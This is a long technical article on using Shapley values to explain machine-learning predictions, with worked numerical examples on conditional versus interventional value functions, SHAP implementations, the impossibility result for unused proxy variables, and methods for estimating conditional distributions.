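# Shapley values as measures of variable importance: the dilemma over unused variables and the gap between the numbers and what people expect of an explanation

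## How a prediction becomes a cooperative game

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group has earned among its members. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. It belongs to cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory about what groups can achieve together and how they might share the gains. Economists use it to split costs and profits. Since the late 2010s it has also become a standard tool for explaining machine-learning models. In this use, the input variables are the players, the prediction is the payoff, and a variable's share measures how much it mattered.

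Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 640 when the average applicant gets 700. A Shapley explanation divides the 60-point shortfall into one number per variable, called an attribution, say −45 for debt, −25 for income and +10 for age. Producing and using these attributions requires deciding what the players are, what a group of variables is worth without the others, and how to read the result. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argued that these decisions cause real problems, above all a "catch-22" over variables that the model ignores. Starting with a game that has no model in it makes it easiest to see where the decisions come in.

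### The game and the division

A cooperative game consists of n players and a value function v. The value function assigns each coalition, meaning any subset of the players, the amount it could earn by itself. The empty coalition earns nothing, so v(∅) = 0.

Take two players, a and b. Alone, a earns 2. Alone, b earns 4. Together they earn 10. How should they split the 10?

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the increase in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This depends on who is already in the coalition. For example, a adds 2 to the empty coalition but 6 to a coalition containing only b. Shapley's solution is to average each player's marginal contribution over every possible order in which the players can join one at a time.

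| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 2 | 8 |
| b, then a | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

So a gets 4 and b gets 6. With n players there are n! orders, and player i's share is

φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of ( v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i) ).

Many orders put the same set S ahead of i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so S turns up |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! times. Grouping the orders by S gives the version that most papers print:

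φ(i) = the sum, over all S without i, of ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

With three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either one of the others, and 1/3 for joining both. Each coalition size therefore gets the same total weight, however many coalitions of that size there are.

Why this average, when one could think of others? The usual defence is a list of four axioms:

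- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players earn together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games and we add the worths, each player's shares add too.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, record the short form of the argument, and it works nicely on the game above. Split that game into three simpler ones: one pays 2 whenever a is present, one pays 4 whenever b is present, and one pays 4 only when both are. The null-player axiom, with efficiency, hands the 2 to a and the first 4 to b. Symmetry and efficiency split the last 4 evenly. Additivity then lets us add up the pieces, 2 + 2 for a and 4 + 2 for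 b, which gives 4 and 6 again. Every game splits into pieces of this kind in exactly one way, so there is no freedom left. (Additivity carries much of the weight here, and it is also the axiom that game theorists find hardest to defend as obvious.)

### A model has no output for half its inputs

A model can produce the same numbers. Let a and b be independent variables, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the model be f = 2a + 4b + 4ab. The four possible inputs give outputs of 10, −6, −2 and −2, which average to zero. We want to explain the prediction of 10 at (1, 1).

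The full coalition is worth 10. To find v(a), we would need the model's output when a is 1 and b is absent. A firm can send b home for the day and see what a earns alone, but a fitted function needs all its inputs at once, so f(1, nothing) is undefined. We therefore have to choose how to define v for coalitions that leave out a variable. Shapley's theorem doesn't guide that choice, because it takes v as given. It guarantees a unique division of each game, regardless of how the game was constructed.

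One could train a separate model on every subset of the variables and compare the predictions, but this takes 2ⁿ models for n variables and explains a whole family of models rather than the one in question. One could instead replace absent variables with a fixed reference value, such as zero, but the result then depends heavily on the reference. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Each variable gets one half when the reference is (0, 0), but x₂ gets the full value of 1 when the reference is (1, 0).

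Most papers instead average the output over plausible values of the absent variables, and they do this in two different ways. Below, X is a random row of the data, x is the row we are explaining, and E denotes an average.

The conditional value function averages the absent variables over their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] − E[ f(X) ].

The interventional value function averages them over their own distribution and ignores the known ones:

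v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] − E[ f(X) ].

Some authors call the conditional version observational and the interventional version marginal. Subtracting the average prediction makes v(∅) zero. Many papers carry the average as a separate constant instead, which doesn't change the shares. Efficiency here means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which is why the bank's three numbers add up to −60.

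When the variables are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the others, so the two functions agree. In the example, with a fixed at 1, b is +1 or −1 equally often, so the output is 10 or −6 and the average is 2. With b fixed at 1, the output is 10 or −2 and the average is 4. So v(a) = 2, v(b) = 4 and v(ab) = 10, which is the game from the table, and the shares are 4 and 6. The shares also follow from the formula for f, since each variable gets its own term and half of the interaction 4ab.

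Without the interaction, the function would be f = 2a + 4b, and the shares of a and b would be 2 and 4. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, state the general rule that in a linear model with independent variables, a variable's share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average (value minus average). Most people would accept this rule without game theory. Shapley values add something beyond it when variables interact or depend on each other.

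To show the effect of dependence, we can keep the same model and change the data so that b always equals a. Only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) now occur, the average prediction is 4, and there are 6 points to explain at (1, 1).

On the conditional reading, if we learn that a is 1, we also know that b is 1, so the expected output rises from 4 to 10. Each variable alone is worth 6, both together are worth 6, and each variable's share is 3. On the interventional reading, we hold a at 1 and draw b from its own distribution, so the expected output is the average of 10 and −6, which is 2. That gives v(a) = 2 − 4 = −2, v(b) = 4 − 4 = 0 and v(ab) = 10 − 4 = 6, so a's share is 2 and b's is 4.

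Both calculations are correct, and they use the same model, input and prediction. The conditional shares reflect what we can infer about the prediction from each value, given how the variables are related in the data, while the interventional shares reflect how the function uses each value.

A variable c is unused if changing it never changes the model's output while the other inputs stay fixed, that is, if f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in c. Kumar and colleagues call this a variable with "no interventional effect". The null-player axiom gives zero to any variable that adds nothing to the value function v. Whether an unused variable of the model f meets that condition depends on which value function is chosen, and the dilemma arises from this dependence.

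### From regression to SHAP

Statisticians had the idea of averaging over orders long before it was used to explain neural networks. In 1987 William Kruskal took up the old problem of measuring how important each variable in a regression is. He noted that if the variables have a natural order, one can calculate what proportion of the variance the first accounts for, then what proportion of the remainder the next accounts for, and so on. Usually there is no natural order, so Kruskal proposed doing this for every order and averaging the results.

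Lipovetsky and Conklin made the game explicit in 2001. As Kumar and colleagues recount, the worth of a coalition of variables, v(S), is R², the share of variance explained by a linear model built on those variables, and the Shapley value divides the total R² among the variables. Fitting a regression on fewer variables is ordinary practice, so v(S) doesn't have to be invented for the game.

The problems start when people use Shapley values to explain single predictions from a model that is already built. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first proposing this in 2010. Their method, which they developed further in a 2014 paper, avoids retraining the model. It removes a variable by averaging the model's output over values drawn from the training data, and it samples from the possible coalitions instead of going through all of them. In 2016, Datta,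 Sen and Zick built a related method called Quantitative Input Influence, which they openly described as an intervention on the inputs that breaks their correlations.

Most people who know of this approach know it through Lundberg and Lee. Their short 2016 paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, presented their approach as an extension of Štrumbelj's. Their 2017 paper named it SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and showed that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction as a constant plus one number per variable. Lundberg and Lee then proved that Shapley values are the only choice of those numbers that has three properties they considered desirable. Local accuracy requires the constant and the numbers to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires an absent variable to get zero. Consistency requires that a variable's number not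 fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.

This theorem applies only once a way of representing absent variables, and so v, has been chosen, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the choice of v stays open. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SHAP is the only correct explanation of its type, though it is often read that way. In the example where b equals a, one choice of v gives 3 and 3 as the unique Shapley division, and another gives 2 and 4.

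### What SHAP defines and what it computes

Lundberg and Lee chose the conditional expectation, E[ f(z) | z_S ], as the v that defines SHAP values, reasoning that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. Conditional expectations are hard to compute because each coalition has a different one, and twenty variables already have more than a million coalitions. Lundberg and Lee therefore present two optional assumptions that make the calculation easier. If the variables are independent, the conditional average becomes the interventional one. If the model is also linear, it is enough to plug in the average value of each absent variable.

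The general-purpose algorithm in the paper is KernelSHAP, which turns the Shapley value into a regression problem. It evaluates v on many coalitions and fits a constant plus one number per variable by weighted least squares. A coalition of size s gets the weight

(n − 1) / ( C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ),

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, which forces the fit to be exact there. On the two-variable game one can do it by hand. The fit wants a's number near 2 and b's near 4, with equal weight on both, and the two must sum to 10. Least squares spreads the missing 4 evenly, and out come 4 and 6.

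The regression in KernelSHAP works with any value function. The R package shapr, which Jullum and colleagues maintain, runs an extended version of it on conditional values. Lundberg and Lee also define the values conditionally, but KernelSHAP as they published it fills in the absent variables with draws that ignore the known ones, which makes the computation interventional.

Kumar and colleagues compare the definitions of the methods of the time with their computations. The two differ in KernelSHAP and in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method. They match in Quantitative Input Influence, which is interventional in both, and in the methods that researchers later built to estimate conditional values properly. Jullum and colleagues likewise note that Lundberg and Lee defined one function but suggested a method that estimates another.

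The definition and the algorithm give the same values when the variables are independent. Otherwise the values can differ, and a user who relies on the definition can misinterpret the algorithm's output. In the example where b equals a, the definition gives 3 and 3, but the algorithm returns 2 and 4.

TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models made of decision trees, has an interventional version and a "path-dependent" version. The path-dependent version follows the branches that the known variables determine. Where a split depends on an absent variable, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. This version tries to estimate the conditional average without extra data, but Jullum and colleagues regard it as often severely biased in practice.

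With the default settings of shap, the Python library that grew out of this work, the attributions for a tree model depend on whether the user supplies a background dataset. According to the SHAP documentation, the tree explainer's default has been "auto" since version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025. Under this setting, the package computes interventional values if the user supplies a background dataset and uses the path-dependent method otherwise. Gnasso (2026) writes in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that recent releases default to the interventional function, but this is true only for users who supply background data. Those users were already getting interventional values in 2022, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes. Two analysts explaining the same tree model's output for the same loan applicant can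 therefore report different attributions if only one of them supplies a background dataset.

The kernel explainer is always interventional, because it replaces an absent variable with values from the background data. The package's main interface also takes a background data matrix as the standard way of hiding variables. Conditional values are available for linear models, but users have to select a separate masking option. Most of this applies to version 0.52.0, from May 2026, and the change list for the 0.53.0 release candidate includes no new default. So most people who say "SHAP values" mean interventional ones, except those who use the tree explainer without supplying data.

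### One prediction or a whole dataset

The attributions so far explain one prediction. People often want a ranking of the variables over all the data instead, and the two are easy to confuse because both are called Shapley values.

Go back to f = 2a + 4b + 4ab with a and b independent, and work out the shares at all four inputs.

| Input (a, b) | Prediction | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|---|
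| (1, 1) | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, −1) | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The model uses a, but at (1, −1) the share of a is zero because the term 2a contributes 2 and half of the interaction takes 2 away. So a zero in one explanation is not evidence that the model ignores the variable.

Averaging each column of the table gives zero for both variables, so the averages can't rank them. The common fix is to average the absolute values instead, which gives 2 for a and 4 for b.

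A more principled route is to define a new game about the dataset as a whole. Lipovetsky and Conklin's R² game was already of this type. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global ExplanationS), a recent relative, defines a coalition's worth as how much it improves the model's predictive performance. Gnasso studies a version that scores each coalition by how closely its conditional average matches the model's output, measured by squared error. In the example, the output has a variance of 36. Knowing a removes 4 of it, knowing b removes 16, and knowing both removes all 36. The Shapley value of a in this game is therefore (4 + 20)/2 = 12, and that of b is (16 + 32)/2 = 24.

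Over the whole dataset, b is twice as important as a by either method. At (1, 1), b contributes one and a half times as much as a. At (−1, 1), a contributes more than b, and in the opposite direction.

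## The dilemma over unused variables, worked in numbers

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income and ignores their postcode, but postcode predicts income fairly well. Does postcode matter to the score? Changing an applicant's postcode would not change the score, but someone who knew only the postcode could guess the score better than someone who knew nothing.

Kumar and colleagues call this the "indirect influence" debate. If changing a variable never changes the output, one can write the same model without it, so perhaps it shouldn't count as an input. But the variable may be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about another variable that does affect the output. Some researchers want explanations to credit proxies, since this can expose a model that discriminates through them. Others find it paradoxical to credit a variable the model never uses.

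Conditional Shapley values can credit a variable the model doesn't use, while interventional ones never do. Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between them as a catch-22. Conditional values require modeling how all the variables relate to each other, and interventional values require running the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) replies that each approach is meaningful in its proper context. Even if this is right, choosing either one means giving something up, and a very small example can show what.

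### One prediction, many models

Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let them always be equal. Only (0,0) and (1,1) ever occur. Now take the models

f = x1 + c(x1 − x2),

one for each number c. The bracket is zero on every row that can occur, so all of these models predict 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), and no test on real data could tell them apart. They differ only at (1,0), where the output is 1 + c, and at (0,1), where it is −c. With c = 0 the model is simply x1 and doesn't use x2. With c = −1 it is simply x2 and doesn't use x1.

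The average prediction is 1/2, so at (1,1) there is 1/2 to divide.

In the conditional calculation, learning that x1 is 1 tells us that x2 is 1 too, so the expected prediction rises from 1/2 to 1. The same happens if we learn x2 first. Whichever variable we learn first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each variable's share is 1/4, whatever the value of c.

The interventional shares are computed by fixing one variable and drawing the other from its own distribution. With x1 fixed at 1, the output is 1 or 1 + c, which averages 1 + c/2. Subtracting the mean output of 1/2 gives v(x1) = 1/2 + c/2. With x2 fixed at 1, the output is 1 or −c, which averages 1/2 − c/2, so v(x2) = −c/2. Fixing both gives a value of 1/2. Whichever variable is fixed first, x1 adds 1/2 + c/2 and x2 adds −c/2, so these are their shares.

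| c | Model | Conditional shares of x1, x2 | Interventional shares of x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| −1/2 | (x1 + x2)/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| −1 | x2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| 10 | 11x1 − 10x2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 5.5, −5 |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) present the case c = 0 in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They argue on causal grounds that the 1/4 for x2 is a mistake, but explain that it doesn't break the null-player axiom, since x2 adds 1/2 to the empty coalition in the conditional game.

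Anyone who wants unused variables to get zero therefore needs a separate axiom about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi stated one in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019): if the function is insensitive to a variable, that variable gets zero. We can call this the model dummy axiom. Interventional values satisfy it and conditional values don't. In a diabetes prediction task, their linear model left 7 of its 10 variables unused, but conditional values gave those seven nonzero attributions.

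Some of that credit may come from thin data. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, describe this problem for conditional averages taken straight from the rows of a dataset. If no other row shares any of the applicant's values, every coalition except the empty one matches only the applicant's row, so all the variables get equal shares whether or not the model uses them. Thin data can't explain the credit in the example with x1 and x2, because the distribution there is known exactly.

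The interventional shares at c = 10 look no better. The prediction is half a point above average, and the explanation is +5.5 for x1 and −5 for x2. A reader would think that x2 = 1 greatly lowers the prediction, but every row in the data with x2 = 1 has the higher prediction. The large numbers come entirely from the outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), which are 11 and −10, and no real case will produce either output.

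### Three requirements that cannot all hold

Could a cleverer value function avoid both problems? Suppose we want a rule for attributions, based on Shapley values or not, that meets three requirements:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Model dummy: an unused variable gets zero.
- Possible data only: if two models agree on every input that can occur, they get the same attributions.

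At (1,1), the rule must give zero to x2 in the model with c = 0, which ignores x2, and zero to x1 in the model with c = −1, which ignores x1. The two models agree on all possible data, so their attributions must be the same, and both variables get zero in both models. But efficiency requires the two attributions to add up to 1/2, so no such rule exists.

The proof doesn't use coalitions, symmetry or additivity, so replacing Shapley's formula with another one won't resolve the dilemma. It doesn't need full efficiency either, only that *some* variable gets credit when a prediction differs from the average. Any two of the requirements are compatible: interventional values meet the first two, conditional values meet the first and third, and a rule that gives every variable zero meets the last two.

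Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove the results this argument uses for the two standard value functions: conditional attributions depend only on how the model behaves on the data, and an unused variable is a null player in the interventional game. They also construct a model that outputs 1 on a rectangle of impossible inputs and 0 everywhere else. On real data it is identical to a model that always outputs 0, yet it gets nonzero interventional attributions. In practice, they worry about firms that retrain models periodically, since the explanations can change a lot while the predictions hardly change.

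Yeh and colleagues nevertheless tried to combine the advantages of both approaches. Their method, Joint Baseline Shapley, replaces absent variables with fixed reference values and multiplies the model's output by the probability of the resulting input. An impossible input has probability zero, so the model's output there has no effect. In the example, with (0,0) as the reference, the full coalition is worth 1 × 1/2 and the others are worth 0. Each variable gets 1/4 whatever the value of c, so x2 still gets credit even though the model doesn't use it.

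This doesn't break the axioms Yeh and colleagues chose, because they changed two of them. Their dummy axiom covers only variables that affect neither the model nor the data density, and in the example x2 affects the density. Their efficiency axiom makes the shares add up to a change in the product of output and probability, which is not the quantity most users want explained.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example in which x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables and the model is exp(x1²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), which cancels the model exactly, so the product of the model and the density depends only on x2. A version of the method that averages over many reference values therefore assigns zero to x1, the only variable the model uses.

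Taufiq and colleagues instead propose ManifoldShap, which draws absent variables as the interventional function does but keeps only the draws that land in a region where data occur. If that region contains just (0,0) and (1,1), the shares are again 1/4 each. They acknowledge a trade-off between robustness and "causal accuracy", and the user sets the balance by choosing how large the region is.

A newer impossibility theorem sounds very similar but concerns retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when variables are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful to each trained model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning without ties. Equally good models can rank two collinear variables in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking has to reverse when one such model replaces the other. The paper reports unstable attributions in 68%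 of 77 public datasets and proposes averaging the attributions over many retrained models and accepting ties. Averaging the interventional shares for c = 0 and c = −1 gives 1/4 and 1/4, which happen to be the conditional shares.

### Impossible combinations and rare ones

The three requirements conflict only if (1,0) and (0,1) never occur. Suppose instead that x1 and x2 agree with probability 1 − e, where e > 0, and that the two mismatched inputs are equally likely. The model that outputs x1 and the model that outputs x2 then give different predictions on a fraction e of real rows. With enough data we can tell which model we have, so a rule can treat them differently. Interventional values now satisfy all three requirements, because every input they use can occur.

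Conditional values still credit x2 when the model is x1, but they credit it less. Learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected prediction from 1/2 to 1 − e, and once x1 is known, x2 adds nothing. Its share is half of (1/2 − e), that is,

(1 − 2e)/4.

This is 1/4 when the variables always agree (e = 0), 0.2 when they disagree in one row out of ten (e = 0.1), and zero when they are independent (e = 1/2). For any e above zero, crediting x2 means choosing to credit proxies, since giving it no credit is no longer logically ruled out.

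A single impossible combination isn't always enough to produce the clash. In the original example, getting from (0,0) to (1,1) means changing both variables at once, because (0,1) and (1,0) are impossible. With finitely many inputs, the proof works whenever the possible inputs fall into separate groups like this, with no route between them that changes one variable at a time. If there is always such a route, a crude rule meets all three requirements. It gives zero to every variable that a model could leave out while making the same predictions on possible data, and splits the total evenly among the others.

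Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give an example of this milder kind. It has three binary variables, and all combinations are equally common except (1,1,0), which is impossible. The model is x1 − 2x2, so it never uses x3. Their method, cohort Shapley, averages predictions over the observed rows that match the target on the known variables, which for binary variables makes it a conditional Shapley value. At (0,0,0) it gives x3 a share of 2/63. Learning first that x3 is 0 raises the expected prediction by 2/21, from −3/7 to −1/3, because the missing row would have had a below-average prediction. This step has a weight of 1/3, and x3 adds nothing when it is learned later.

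Real datasets often have the gaps that cause the full clash. A variable with three categories, say renting, owning and other, often enters a model as three columns of 0s and 1s, with exactly one 1 in each row. Moving from one category to another therefore changes two columns. Any one column follows from the other two, so one can rewrite any model to ignore any one of them without changing its predictions on real data.

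Rare combinations can cause nearly as much trouble as impossible ones. The interventional shares in the example don't depend on e, so at c = 10 they stay at 5.5 and −5. Suppose x1 and x2 disagree in one row out of 10,000. The models with c = 0 and c = 10 then have a mean squared difference of 0.01, and a sample of 1,000 rows has about a 90% chance of containing no mismatched row. The interventional share of x1 differs by 5 between the two models, while its conditional share differs by 0.001. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a more general result. Even when every combination is possible, models that are arbitrarily close on the data can have interventional attributions that are far apart if the dependence between variables is strong enough.

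Taufiq and colleagues showed both failures in one experiment. They drew x1 and x2 from normal distributions with a correlation of 0.85 and explained the model f = x1 at 500 points. The conditional share of the unused x2 is then 0.425 times the value of x2, and it exceeded the share of x1 in size at more than 30% of the points. With interventional values, the share of x2 was never the larger one. The researchers then added 5x2 to the model's output, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data, which left the test error at zero. Interventional values now ranked x2 first at more than half of the points. ManifoldShap ranked x2 first at 4% of the points before the change and at about 10% after it.

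## Letting unused variables receive importance

Redlining is the classic reason to want an explanation that gives importance to a variable the model doesn't use. A lender leaves race out of its decisions but uses the applicant's postcode, which predicts race well in a segregated city. An auditor who changes the race on an application and gets the same decision back learns very little about whether postcode is acting as a proxy for race.

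Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, built an audit to detect this kind of influence. The usual audit replaces a variable with random noise and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. Adler and colleagues also change the other columns, just enough that none of them helps to predict the audited variable, and then measure the fall in accuracy without retraining the model. Because they treat one column at a time, they can't guarantee that combinations of columns contain no information about the variable.

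One test compared direct and indirect audits on 6,000 made-up rows in two classes. Column A held the row number, B held twice the row number, and C held minus the row number, so each column determined the other two. A decision tree trained on these data split only once, on A. In the direct audit, scrambling A cut the tree's accuracy from 100% to 50%, while scrambling B or C did not change it. In the indirect audit, accuracy fell to 50% for A and to 53% for both B and C.

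Kumar and colleagues point out that conditional Shapley values rest on the same idea, since a variable gets credit if it helps to predict the others. The audit scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so B and C can score almost as high as A. But Shapley values divide a fixed total, so three perfect copies get a third each, and every added proxy reduces the credit given to the variable the model uses.

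To look for redlining this way, the auditor has to enter race as a player even though the model has no such input. Conditional averages allow this because the auditor can compute the average score among applicants of a given race even when the model doesn't use race. A nonzero share then means that race carries information about the score. The auditor can't tell from the share whether postcode is in the model as a stand-in for race or because it predicts repayment for some other reason.

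### Staying with inputs that can occur

The other argument for conditional values is about estimating the prediction, not about discrimination. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the idea that v(S) should be the best estimate of the prediction from the variables in S alone. The conditional average is the natural candidate because it has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate based on those variables.

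It also avoids evaluating the model on inputs that describe no real person. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) describes a model that uses age and possession of a driver's license. An interventional average can combine an age below 16 with a license, and the model's output for that combination is extrapolation. Jullum and colleagues consider such outputs to have little practical relevance.

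Aas and colleagues go further and say that KernelSHAP, which ignores dependence between variables, can give completely wrong answers. That is true if the right answer is the conditional Shapley value, the standard their simulations use. Someone who wants to know how the function responds to each input would use a different standard, and simulations of this type cannot show which standard is right.

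### Half the credit for a variable the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi argue the opposite case in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, with a model that outputs y² and ignores its other input, x. Only three kinds of row occur:

| Share of rows | x | y | Output y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| almost half | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| a tiny remainder | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The average output is nearly 2.5, so at (5, 5) there are 22.5 points to divide. If we learn first that y is 5, the expected output rises from 2.5 to 25, and learning x adds nothing. If we learn first that x is 5, the expected output rises by the same amount, because the only row with x = 5 is the last one, and learning y adds nothing. Each variable adds 22.5 in one order and 0 in the other, so x and y get 11.25 each. Interventional values would give all 22.5 to y.

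Giving an unused variable a nonzero share breaks no Shapley axiom, although it seems to violate the rule that a player who does nothing gets nothing. It does violate the model dummy axiom, which is about the function f, but Shapley's null-player axiom is about the game v. In the example, v(∅) is 0 and v(x) is 22.5, so x is not a null player, and Shapley's theorem does not require its share to be zero. Sundararajan and Najmi accept this, but they object that people find the axioms convincing as statements about the model, and that the axioms lose their natural meaning when they apply only to a v that mixes the model with the data.

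With interventional values, the two rules agree on unused variables. Fixing an unused variable x changes neither the model's output nor the values we draw for y, so every average stays the same. With conditional values, learning x changes which rows we average over, so an unused variable is guaranteed to be a null player only if it is independent of all the others.

A variable that the model uses can also be a null player in the conditional game. Let a and b each be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let them always be equal, and let the model be a − b. The model uses both variables, but its output is 0 on every row that can occur, so every coalition has value 0 in the conditional game and both variables are null players. The interventional shares at (1, 1) are +1/2 for a and −1/2 for b.

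Rozenfeld gives a formula for how much credit an unused variable gets in a simple case. Take a linear model with two variables, x1 and x2, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ. If the model's coefficient on x1 is zero and its coefficient on x2 is β, the conditional share of x1 is

(ρ/2) × β × x1.

(This assumes that the average of each variable given the other lies on a straight line, as it does for normal variables.)

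Suppose the lender's model adds 20 points for each standard deviation of income above average and uses nothing else. A postcode index has a correlation of 0.6 with income. An applicant's income is one standard deviation above average and her postcode index is one standard deviation below, so her score is 20 points above average. The formula gives postcode a share of −6 and income the remaining 26. Someone who learned her postcode first would expect a score 12 points below average, and would raise that estimate by 32 on learning her income. If she takes the −6 to mean that her address lowers her score by 6 points, she is mistaken, because moving house would leave her score unchanged.

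Sundararajan and Najmi worry about this mistake in fairness reviews. A firm may make sure that a model doesn't use a sensitive variable, and the explanation can still give that variable a large share. But an auditor looking for proxies would want to see that share. It correctly reflects what we can learn about the score from the variable's value, but it is misleading when read as the effect of changing that value.

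### Two further complaints

Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional values are not linear in the model. If one model is the sum of two others, its attributions should be the sums of theirs. In their example, the first model is y², with y as the only player, so y gets 22.5. The second model is x, with x as the only player, so y gets 0. The sum, y² + x, has 26.5 points to divide at (5, 5), and each variable gets 13.25, whereas linearity would give y 22.5.

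This complaint seems weaker than it looks, because the set of players changes partway through the example. If x and y are both players in all three games, then y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. Conditional averages are linear in the model and Shapley values are linear in v, so the shares always add up when the list of players is fixed. The paper also reports large failures of linearity for an ensemble of two small trees, and by the same reasoning these can arise only if the trees' games have different players. The example does show that the shares depend on whether the analyst lists an unused variable as a player.

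The second complaint, which is more serious in practice, is that conditional Shapley values give every variable an equal share when none of a patient's values occurs in any other row. Sundararajan and Najmi found that their diabetes data were close to this condition. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements made all ten attributions identical.

The diabetes model is simple. It predicts how far the disease will progress in a year, using data on 442 patients, and the fitting method kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Some of the importance assigned to the seven unused variables must come from real correlation and some from sparse data, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. The researchers also tried averaging over patients with similar values, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The attributions changed with the range, and the researchers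 saw no clear way to choose one.

### What someone has to estimate

Rows that match exactly are usually too few, so anyone who wants conditional values has to estimate them. The work goes roughly like this.

For each coalition, we need the distribution of the absent variables given the known ones. With d variables there are 2^d coalitions. All but the empty and full coalitions require a conditional distribution, so ten variables require 1,022. Each distribution also depends on the values of the known variables. For example, the distribution of income given age is different for a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old.

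A credit model learns how income and age relate to repayment, but it doesn't have to learn how they relate to each other. To compute conditional values, the analyst must therefore build a second model, of the data, and its errors affect the explanation of the credit model. Kumar and colleagues count this as one of the two main drawbacks of conditional values, along with having to choose which variables count as players.

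Once the distribution is estimated, the typical method draws absent values from it, runs the model on each completed input, and averages the results. With 1,000 draws per coalition, ten variables need about a million runs of the model for a single prediction. Sampling coalitions reduces the number of runs. Jullum and colleagues report that an improved sampling scheme matches standard KernelSHAP using 5% to 50% of the coalitions, but each sampled coalition still needs its own conditional average.

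Path-dependent TreeSHAP skips most of this work by reusing the counts of training rows stored in the trees. But as Kumar and colleagues explain, it cannot credit a variable that appears in no tree, because the trees hold no information about that variable's distribution. For example, if a tree computes y² and x is known but y is absent, the tree has no split on x to follow. The method therefore averages over all the branches and gets 2.5, the same value as when x was unknown. This gives x a share of 0, whereas its true conditional share is 11.25. In the redlining case, the method would give race a share of zero, however closely race tracked the score.

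### Ways of filling in the absent variables

Aas and colleagues proposed the first set of estimators, and the simplest of them treats the variables as jointly normal. Their conditional distributions are then normal too, and can be computed for every coalition from a single table of means and covariances. If two standardized variables have a correlation of 0.6 and one of them is 1, the method draws the other from a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and variance 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

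Incomes and counts are rarely normally distributed. The Gaussian copula handles skewed variables by using their ranks to convert each one to a normal scale, sampling the absent variables on that scale, and converting the samples back. It still assumes that the dependence between the variables is that of a joint normal distribution, which can be badly wrong if, say, two variables move together only when both are low.

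The empirical method makes no such assumption. It weights each training row by how close the row is to the applicant on the known variables, and takes the absent values from the heavily weighted rows. The user sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. If they hardly fall, every row counts equally and the method becomes ordinary KernelSHAP. If they fall very fast and the applicant's own row is in the data, only that row counts, and the variables again get equal shares for every applicant. In tests by Aas and colleagues, the method worked very well when only a few variables were known, but did worse than the normal and copula methods when more were known, because it is hard to find rows that closely match the applicant on many variables at once. Aas and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with the empirical method used for coalitions of up to about three variables.

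Generative methods learn to produce the absent values. One method fits a decision tree for each coalition and samples from the training rows that fall in the same leaf as the applicant. Another, vaeac, trains a single neural network to fill in the masked entries for any coalition.

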